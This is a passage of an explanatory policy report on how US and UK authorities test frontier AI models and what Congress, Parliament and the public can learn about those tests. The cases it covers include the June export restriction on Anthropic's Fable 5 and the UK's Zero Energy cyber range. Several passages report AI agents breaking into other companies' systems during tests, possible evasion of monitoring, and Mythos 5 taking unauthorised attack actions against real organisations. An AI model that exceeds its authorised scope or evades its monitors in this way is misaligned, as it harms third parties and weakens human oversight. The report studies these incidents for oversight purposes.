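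The people reported to have shaped the decision were mostly political officials and business leaders. Transformer called it the outcome of a "war of influence" among Bessent, David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It also relayed Politico's list of participants in the early discussions, which included Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides. The list did not include Fall, who held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Trump had the final authority. The Washington Post's sources said officials decided to ask him to authorise the controls, and Axios' official said Lutnick acted at his direction.

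Kessler gave Congress a different impression. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that a member asked him about Jassy's warning at a House budget hearing. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation" of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

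A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. If officials ran those tests after Jassy's warning and before the letter, they had little more than a day. The official did not say who ran the tests, what they covered or what they found.

Kessler's account and Transformer's could both be partly right. CAISI could have written an evaluation that officials mentioned in their meetings but that changed no one's mind. The document and its date might settle the question, but the government has released neither. If CAISI had found the safeguards adequate, secrecy would have let officials disregard that finding before the decision without explaining why in public. Secrecy also let Kessler cite CAISI when a member of Congress later asked for a technical basis, without producing any of its work.

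Evaluations seem to have mattered more when the government lifted the controls. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, again citing a US official, that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient. The company then made further fixes, which the heads of various agencies gradually approved. This is the case's best evidence that government testers affected an outcome, but it comes from one unnamed official whose administration had an interest in showing that the process was technical.

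Anthropic described CAISI's view differently, writing in its 30 June announcement that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true if CAISI considered the safeguards very strong overall but wanted this particular gap closed. But if CAISI already thought this highly of the old safeguards on 12 June, its opinion was a reason not to force the model offline. The official and the company each had reasons to describe CAISI's view in a way that favoured them. CAISI has not released its own account, and the White House had reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.

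### Whether secrecy was necessary

The government had serious reasons to act fast. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. If he was right, each hour that Fable 5 stayed online gave attackers more time, and publishing the evidence would have taught more people how to misuse the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also complained that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to the company said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

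The danger of teaching attackers is a much stronger reason to keep details from the public than from Anthropic, which had built the model, would have to repair it and had already heard from Amazon. Yet the company said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had probably prompted the order.

Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic reported that every model it tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had the most to gain from this finding, but cybersecurity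 experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

Those experts could not fully test the case for the restriction because they did not have the government's evidence and could not compare Fable 5 with competing models while it was offline. Customers knew even less, so a hospital or software company that depended on Fable 5 could not judge whether the danger was real or how long the restriction would last.

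Even with all the evidence, people might have disagreed about how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses, which unlock answers that are probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and from universal jailbreaks. There was no agreed standard for acting on any of these, though Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal scores a bypass on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first point, given the comparison with weaker models. The government might give more weight to the other three, or decide that companies should not write the scale officials use to judge their products.

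Because the government published no reason, outsiders also could not rule out a political motive. The administration was already in court with Anthropic for labeling the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. The dispute over Glasswing gives a plausible security reason for singling out Anthropic, but the public knows about that dispute mainly through anonymous officials.

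Just Security suggested that the department could have published guidance on what the threat was, how to end it and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. The department could have done this without explaining how to carry out a bypass. It could also have disclosed who tested the model and when, and whether other models had passed the same test. There was even less reason for secrecy by 30 June, when Anthropic's filter was blocking the reported technique.

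### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order cut off their access. Legion filed its case in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, with Lutnick among the defendants. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set aside the order and planned to seek a temporary block on its enforcement.

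According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs how agencies make decisions) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (under which presidents impose economic sanctions). It also argued that the sanctions law's exemption for "informational materials" protects Fable 5.

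A judge might never have examined the technical evidence. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so the government could have argued that the court should consider only whether the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's strongest argument would then have been that access to a model is not an export, which a judge could decide without examining the test results.

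The case ended before a judge could rule on these questions. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The controls lasted less than three weeks, and courts often need longer than that to review a restriction. The government could therefore use the same power again without a ruling on whether its first use was lawful.

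### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had not planned to do so, but agreed. At first, only a small group of American companies and organisations vetted by the White House could use the models. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI consulted Cairncross's office and the White House science office on the change. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited release was not the company's "preferred" method and that he hoped for a more "sustainable" arrangement.

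Axios reported on 3 July that GPT-5.6 was still on hold and that OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with the government. The administration later approved the release. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval. The White House published no test result to explain either decision, so outsiders do not know whether officials had found a particular danger in GPT-5.6 or wanted time to look for one.

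OpenAI also could learn little from Anthropic's case about what officials would accept, because it could not see those negotiations. Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for approving a model kept changing and were secret "even to the administration itself".

No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public. But the company had good reason to agree, because the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. Kessler made the connection explicit at the July hearing, where he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path that the June executive order describes as voluntary.

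Because the government made a request, customers also had less to challenge in court. Legion could sue over a government letter whose text and legal grounds Bloomberg had published, but a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no comparable order to challenge because OpenAI had formally made the decision itself.

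## What Congress can find out

The lawsuits by Protect Democracy and Legion LegalTech have not led to the release of any test results. Congress can go further than a private litigant, because a committee can demand records without claiming that anyone broke the law. It might want CAISI's findings on Anthropic's new model, which CAISI appears to have tested days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline in June. A member's chances of reading those findings depend largely on which party controls the committees.

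### Asking and compelling

Any member can write to an agency or a company, but neither has to answer. The Justice Department advised in 2017 that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee authorizes it. Agencies may still reply to members without that authority, but the agencies choose what to include.

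A hearing allows follow-up questions, and a witness who knowingly lies commits a crime. Most witnesses come by invitation. In the House, each member usually has five minutes for questions, so a witness can avoid an awkward subject by giving long answers. In July, a member pressed export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler on the analysis behind the June restrictions. Kessler named CAISI but produced none of its work.

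A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over records. A committee can issue one by majority vote, or its chair can if the majority has already delegated that power. The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, which should be easy to show for AI testing while Congress is considering several bills on it. Committees can subpoena developers as well as agencies, and a non-disclosure agreement between the two does not excuse either from complying. Committees often promise to protect trade secrets, but they are not required to.

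Congress's subpoenas are hard to enforce. The House or Senate can vote to hold someone who defies one in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials who withheld documents because the president claimed executive privilege. The chamber can sue instead, but that is slow. In 2011, a House committee subpoenaed records of "Fast and Furious", a bungled operation to track smuggled guns, and the resulting lawsuit did not end until 2019. A company is easier to pressure, since it has no executive privilege of its own and usually wants Congress's goodwill.

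The Freedom of Information Act states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The national cyber director's office therefore could not use the exemptions it claimed against Protect Democracy to refuse a committee that asked for the seven-page testing framework. The Justice Department applies this sentence to requests from a chamber or a committee, usually made through its chair, and treats most individual members like any other requester. An agency that gives a record to Congress does not have to give it to the public, so a committee can receive a document in confidence, as the German parliament could with the bank ratings.

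Minority members can request information from an agency under a 1928 law, which gives that right to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. Courts have not settled whether these requests are enforceable. An appeals court let members sue in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

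The other right comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. The department must give information it obtains under the Act to a committee with jurisdiction if either the chair or the senior minority member asks. The committee may disclose what companies submitted in confidence only if it decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. In 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release figures on licences to supply the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC.

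Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 19 November that committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. The same law should give the committee a claim to Anthropic's correspondence about its licence. Its claim to CAISI's test is weaker, because CAISI got access to the model through a voluntary agreement, not under export-control law.

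### Behind closed doors

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance because of their office, though agencies still ask whether they have a need to know. The law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Those committees are the most obvious audience for the classified benchmark on hacking, since the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. But the NSA could argue that testing a company's product is cybersecurity work, not an intelligence activity, in which case the armed services committees might have a stronger claim to oversee it.

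Staff need clearances, and few aides to individual members hold the highest ones. Agencies can also limit a briefing to members. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was briefed on a secret surveillance programme under rules that kept him from consulting staff or lawyers. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not fully evaluate it. A senator briefed alone on an AI model's virology test would have the same difficulty.

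A member who has heard a classified briefing may not describe it in public. House members swear an oath not to reveal classified information, and a senator who leaks it can be expelled. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in their legislative work. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. Most members who are worried about a secret only hint at it. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had interpreted a surveillance law, but the public did not find out what he meant until Edward Snowden's leaks two years later.

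Either intelligence committee can lawfully vote to publish classified material, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The restrictions on disclosing classified material do not apply to a test result that is confidential but unclassified, unless the committee has agreed to keep it secret. If CAISI's findings were classified, a committee would therefore keep its right to read them but lose most of its freedom to discuss them.

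### Auditors, budgets and privilege

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has a statutory right to agencies' records and has staff with security clearances. At a committee's request, it could sample CAISI's evaluations and check which version of each model the testers used, how long they had it, and what officials did with the results. Congress would learn more from this than from a briefing on a single score. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, although the president or the White House budget director can block a suit over some internal documents. It has no general right to enter a developer's offices or test its models.

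Congress can also hold back money until officials produce a document. A defence law passed in December 2025 withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until he gave committees unedited video of strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs. Withholding money from the national cyber director's office would make more sense than withholding it from CAISI, which has little to lose. A cut to CAISI would also punish its testers for a halt to publication that the White House reportedly ordered.

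Executive privilege limits nearly all these methods. It lets the president withhold communications with close advisers and some national security secrets. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1974 but still ordered President Richard Nixon to surrender his tapes to a criminal court. Courts rarely decide how far it applies against Congress, because Congress and the executive branch usually negotiate a compromise, such as letting members read a document without keeping a copy.

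CAISI's measurements should be hard to withhold on this ground, since they are the work of technical staff at a standards agency and not advice to the president. A memo to the president about how to respond to those measurements would be much easier to protect. The reported plan to have CAISI's senior officials work at the White House could therefore limit what Congress can find out, even if the tests stay the same, because more of the officials' writing would become advice to the president's staff.

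### Letters, and one investigation

Most of the requests in the summer of 2026 came from Democrats, while Republicans chaired every committee. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials about the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. MeriTalk reports that they asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days, in "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". This format was sensible because senators could quote the main answer in public debate, and the administration could keep dangerous details in the annex.

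The senators based their case on competition more than on safety. They argued that if customers think a "black-box" government process can cut off an American model without warning, some will switch to Chinese models. A business that has downloaded an open Chinese model can keep running it whatever either government decides. The senators also asked for a public framework written into law, but the White House decided not to publish its own framework.

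Ten days later, Ro Khanna sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick questions about CAISI's missing reports. Neither his deadline nor the senators' was legally binding, but the demand for publication had support in both parties, as Ted Budd's earlier letter shows.

Other members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* describes two letters of 10 August. In one, 29 members asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during testing and whether the models had evaded its controls. They cited an earlier report that monitoring systems had sometimes been disconnected. In the other, 22 members asked Anthropic which safety measures it had introduced since its agents broke into three companies' systems.

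Greg Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered some questions, which suggests that the company gave a partial answer. OpenAI published its technical report about two weeks after the letter, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted it. Both companies had reasons to explain themselves to customers as well as to Congress, while an agency under orders to stop publishing has no customers to satisfy.

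The September letter from ten House members of both parties told their own leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The members pointed out that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The House was about to recess through the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes.

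Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in that month. Unlike the letter writers, he belonged to the party that controlled the Senate and could have supported him with subpoenas. But the investigation concerns a developer's accident, and even a full account of it would not reveal what CAISI found in its own tests or what officials did with the findings.

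### The new majority

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The members who could only ask for information in August will then be able to vote to compel its disclosure. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey as saying that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hawley will need Democratic support to issue a subpoena.

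Responsibility for AI testing is spread across many committees. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, Foreign Affairs oversees export controls, and the intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA. An inquiry into the June restrictions would involve all of them, and each could obtain part of the information. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. More than two dozen members have joined a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that intends to assess AI failures quickly. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on members' contacts.

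The first opportunity comes before the new Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Senators are most likely to ask about Nvidia, but the committee also oversees export controls and could ask what tests Lutnick had seen before he restricted Anthropic's models.

Congress may soon have more documents to demand. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A committee could subpoena the auditors' reports from the companies, and executive privilege should be less of an obstacle than it would be with an agency.

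Trump will still control the agencies and can veto any bill that would make them disclose more. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects more investigations but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

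### Whom the bills would inform

A statutory reporting duty applies whether or not a member of Congress knows what to ask for, so the wording of the pending bills matters. Several come from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would have required large developers to publish safety reports before releasing new models and to report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. State regulators would also have received incident reports, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

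The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which contains the safety rules, would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce the main recipient of evaluation results. Congress and the public would receive much less.

| | Commerce Department | State attorneys general who opt in | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's risk tests of a new model** | Full results | Public version | Public version | Results, with redactions |
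| **Risks from models used inside a large developer** | Summary, normally every three months | Same summary | Nothing automatically | Nothing |
| **Outside assessment of the largest developers** | Full report, at least every six months | Redacted copy, possibly the full report | Public version | Summary and redacted copy |
| **Critical safety incident** | Report within 72 hours | Same report | Yearly, anonymised and combined with others | Nothing required |
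| **Emergency order against a model** | Issues it | Public version | Full copy within three days | Final orders, with redactions |

In two of these rows, a state attorney general would automatically see more than a US senator. The bill exempts the outside assessments from the Freedom of Information Act. That exemption does not apply to Congress, so a committee could still demand the assessments, but it would first have to suspect that they contained something important.

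Developers could black out trade secrets, security measures and anything that might endanger the public, as long as they described and justified each redaction. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought a developer had removed too much from an outside assessment, the Under Secretary would review the redaction within 30 days. Members of Congress could not trigger such a review. A developer that released a model only to selected users under a security-related confidentiality agreement could also postpone its public report until general release. That could cover a model like Mythos 5, which only chosen organisations could use.

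Under the bill, Congress would learn the most when the government acts. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, four committees would receive the order, the reasons and any technical assessment within three days, in unclassified form as far as possible. If this had been law in June and Lutnick had used this power, the committees would have learned by 15 June whether any assessment accompanied his order. Anthropic could have requested a hearing, where the department would have had to hand over all the information it had relied on.

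Under the bill, the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published test methods relevant to the danger. This gives the department a reason not to publish any, when the White House has already told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. The four committees also do not include the intelligence committees or the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST.

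The Under Secretary would hold most of the information, but the Senate would have no vote on the appointment. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries.

At a confirmation hearing, senators could ask a nominee which results the office would share. Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau and colleagues report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

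The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the bill that deals most directly with CAISI. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. It would establish CAISI in law, give it up to $20 million a year, and keep testing voluntary. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would have allowed the June halt. Information from developers would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could make it public without the developer's consent or use it to regulate that developer's related activities.

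Two committees would receive a yearly report on the unit's budget, its goals and any new AI capabilities that might affect national security. The bill does not require the report to include results for particular models. It lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but provides no similar channel to Congress. Transformer argued that a statutory basis would help protect CAISI from political influence. It may protect CAISI's existence and staffing, but the unit's reports would still depend on a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints.

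Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would bring individual findings to Congress sooner. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities as well as accidents, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Within 48 hours, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs of the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help. Congress could therefore learn of an alarming test result before a model's release, though only a few members would be told.

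Two newer proposals would give the government more control over releases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to test it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

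What Congress could obtain would depend partly on who ran the tests. If government staff ran them, a committee or the GAO could ask the agency for the complete record, including failed runs and disagreements among the testers. If a private organisation ran them, the agency might hold only the final report, and a committee might have to subpoena the organisation for the rest.

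## Britain's AI Security Institute

Government staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test new models that companies voluntarily share with them. AISI publishes more of its findings than CAISI, which the White House reportedly told in June to stop publishing. But AISI still publishes only some of them, and Parliament has had little success in getting information about the rest.

### Access without legal powers

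AISI is part of central government and has no statutory duties or powers. In October 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described its testing as a voluntary collaboration with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI thought might seriously help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), named no power to delay or prohibit the model's release. He pointed to the Procurement Act 2023, which ministers could use to keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and to existing laws on chemical and biological incidents.

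The next month, Baroness Chakrabarti said to him that Britain doesn't require AI to be approved before release, as it does medicines. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while AISI assesses models and helps developers reduce risks beforehand (Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

AISI has announced agreements with individual companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The companies benefit because testers skilled at attacking AI systems tell them about flaws before criminals find them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company's voluntary work with the two agencies strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse.

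AISI and CAISI also have an agreement with each other. The US Department of Commerce announced in April 2024 that the two governments had signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. The partnership has produced joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3.

AISI's closest partner in Britain is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Together they advise companies on defending against AI-assisted attacks, and the NCSC helps AISI design its hardest hacking tests. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These connections give AISI's staff easy access to people with powers they lack.

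Transformer reported that AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would put AISI's funding at a little under $90 million. This may help explain why, in the system cards Transformer examined, developers credited only AISI with finding vulnerabilities. But developers choose whom to credit, so the cards are a poor measure of how much either agency found.

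### What AISI publishes

According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of the results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

At first, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published very little about individual models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) describes partial results for five models that AISI identified only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Several of them answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Readers could not tell which companies had built the models or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

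AISI has since named the models in many of its reports, and it also publishes general trends. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

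### The Zero Energy report

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. It had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI did not deliberately build in a way to break in, as it had in its earlier ranges. Each model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and has to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI told the models this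 goal but not how to reach it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are few, but they rule out a low success rate, because a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would succeed twelve times in a row in only about one in twenty attempts.

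The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

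AISI also misconfigured the network's router, so the models could disguise their traffic as internal traffic and reach internal systems without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are inside a network, and headlines about breaking in overstate the result.

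| | What AISI reported | What readers still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | Results for three OpenAI models | How the public versions perform with safeguards on |
| **Starting point** | The setup error and its effect | Whether the models could have got in from outside |
| **Defences** | Which protections were on or off | Whether the models could evade a security team |
| **Effort** | Median time and cost | How much they could help a human attacker |
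| **Competitors** | A plan to test other developers' models | How those models would perform |

AISI did not measure most of what is missing from the table, so the gaps mostly reflect the test's limits rather than secrecy. AISI disclosed its error and the weaknesses of the simulation, so readers can judge how far to trust the result, but they cannot repeat the test without a version of the model with its safeguards off. The report covers only hacking, so it does not help readers assess the risk from biological viruses.

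AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy comes closest to the second definition. The models received only a goal, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. But because of the setup error, they skipped the first stage of an attack, so the test was not quite end-to-end. The result strongly supports OpenAI's rating but is not enough to establish it alone.

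Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

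AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model, already rated "Critical", within days. The public got AISI's results about two weeks later. The prime minister received them sooner, before his 30 November speech on keeping humans in control of AI, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (TRT Haber). In Pozen's terms, the secret became shallower in stages, and the public could discuss the result only after the model had been released.

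### Who can review the institute

AISI's tests can cause harm, which is one reason for outsiders to review them. In 2026, it disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI investigated this failure itself and decided what to disclose. In October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through the software supply chain, and described security changes to its testing.

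Ministers are responsible for AISI, can ask its staff for anything, and set its priorities. In February 2025, the technology secretary told a select committee that he was replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). Because ministers set these priorities, they are poorly placed to judge whether something important has been left out.

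Select committees of the House of Commons question ministers and officials in public. They can call for witnesses and papers, but they cannot by themselves order a minister to appear or hand over a department's documents. The full House can demand papers through a motion called a humble address. In December 2018, the House found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and they published the advice the next day. That government had no majority of its own, but one with a secure majority can usually defeat such a motion. British MPs therefore face much the same obstacle as the minority party in Congress.

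A parliamentary committee may struggle even to get a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. The committee was studying AI's effects on business and work and had not asked for secret test results, so confidentiality is unlikely to explain the delay.

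The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses, can see classified material. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the committee oversee GCHQ, including the NCSC, but does not name AISI. The committee can oversee other security work in government if the prime minister agrees, so AISI could be added to its remit without a new law. At present, the committee's clearest way to learn about a test is to ask what the NCSC knows.

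Ministers can refuse to give this committee certain sensitive information, including anything from a foreign government that does not consent to sharing it. This is the third-party rule that kept the American search terms from the German parliament. It could cover a classified test question that AISI received from the United States, but it would not cover a secret that came only from OpenAI, because the rule applies only to information from governments.

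The National Audit Office examines whether departments spend money well, and has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs to do so. It could check how AISI chooses models, how long AISI has access to them and whether anyone uses AISI's findings. It is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, so it could report that voluntary testing is poor value for money but not that Parliament should make testing compulsory. Its right of access covers AISI's files but not a developer's.

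### Freedom of information

Anyone can ask for AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act exempts some information absolutely, and other information only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

Section 23 is an absolute exemption for information that comes from or relates to the security bodies, including GCHQ. The NCSC's help improves AISI's tests, but it also brings more of AISI's records under this exemption. A note from the NCSC about the design of Zero Energy would almost certainly be exempt. Section 24 protects other information where national security requires it, and section 27 protects information where disclosure would harm international relations. Both are subject to a public interest test. Section 27 could cover results that CAISI shared in confidence.

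Section 41 protects information that someone else gave the department in confidence. It would suit a developer's description of its model's architecture, but it fits AISI's own findings less well because AISI produced them itself. To withhold those findings, the government would more likely rely on section 43, which protects commercial interests but requires it to weigh the public interest. Another exemption covers unfinished research that an authority intends to publish.

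Anyone whose request is refused under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can read the withheld documents and order their release. Members of Parliament can also use the Act, but it gives them no greater rights than anyone else.

### What Parliament asked and what it was told

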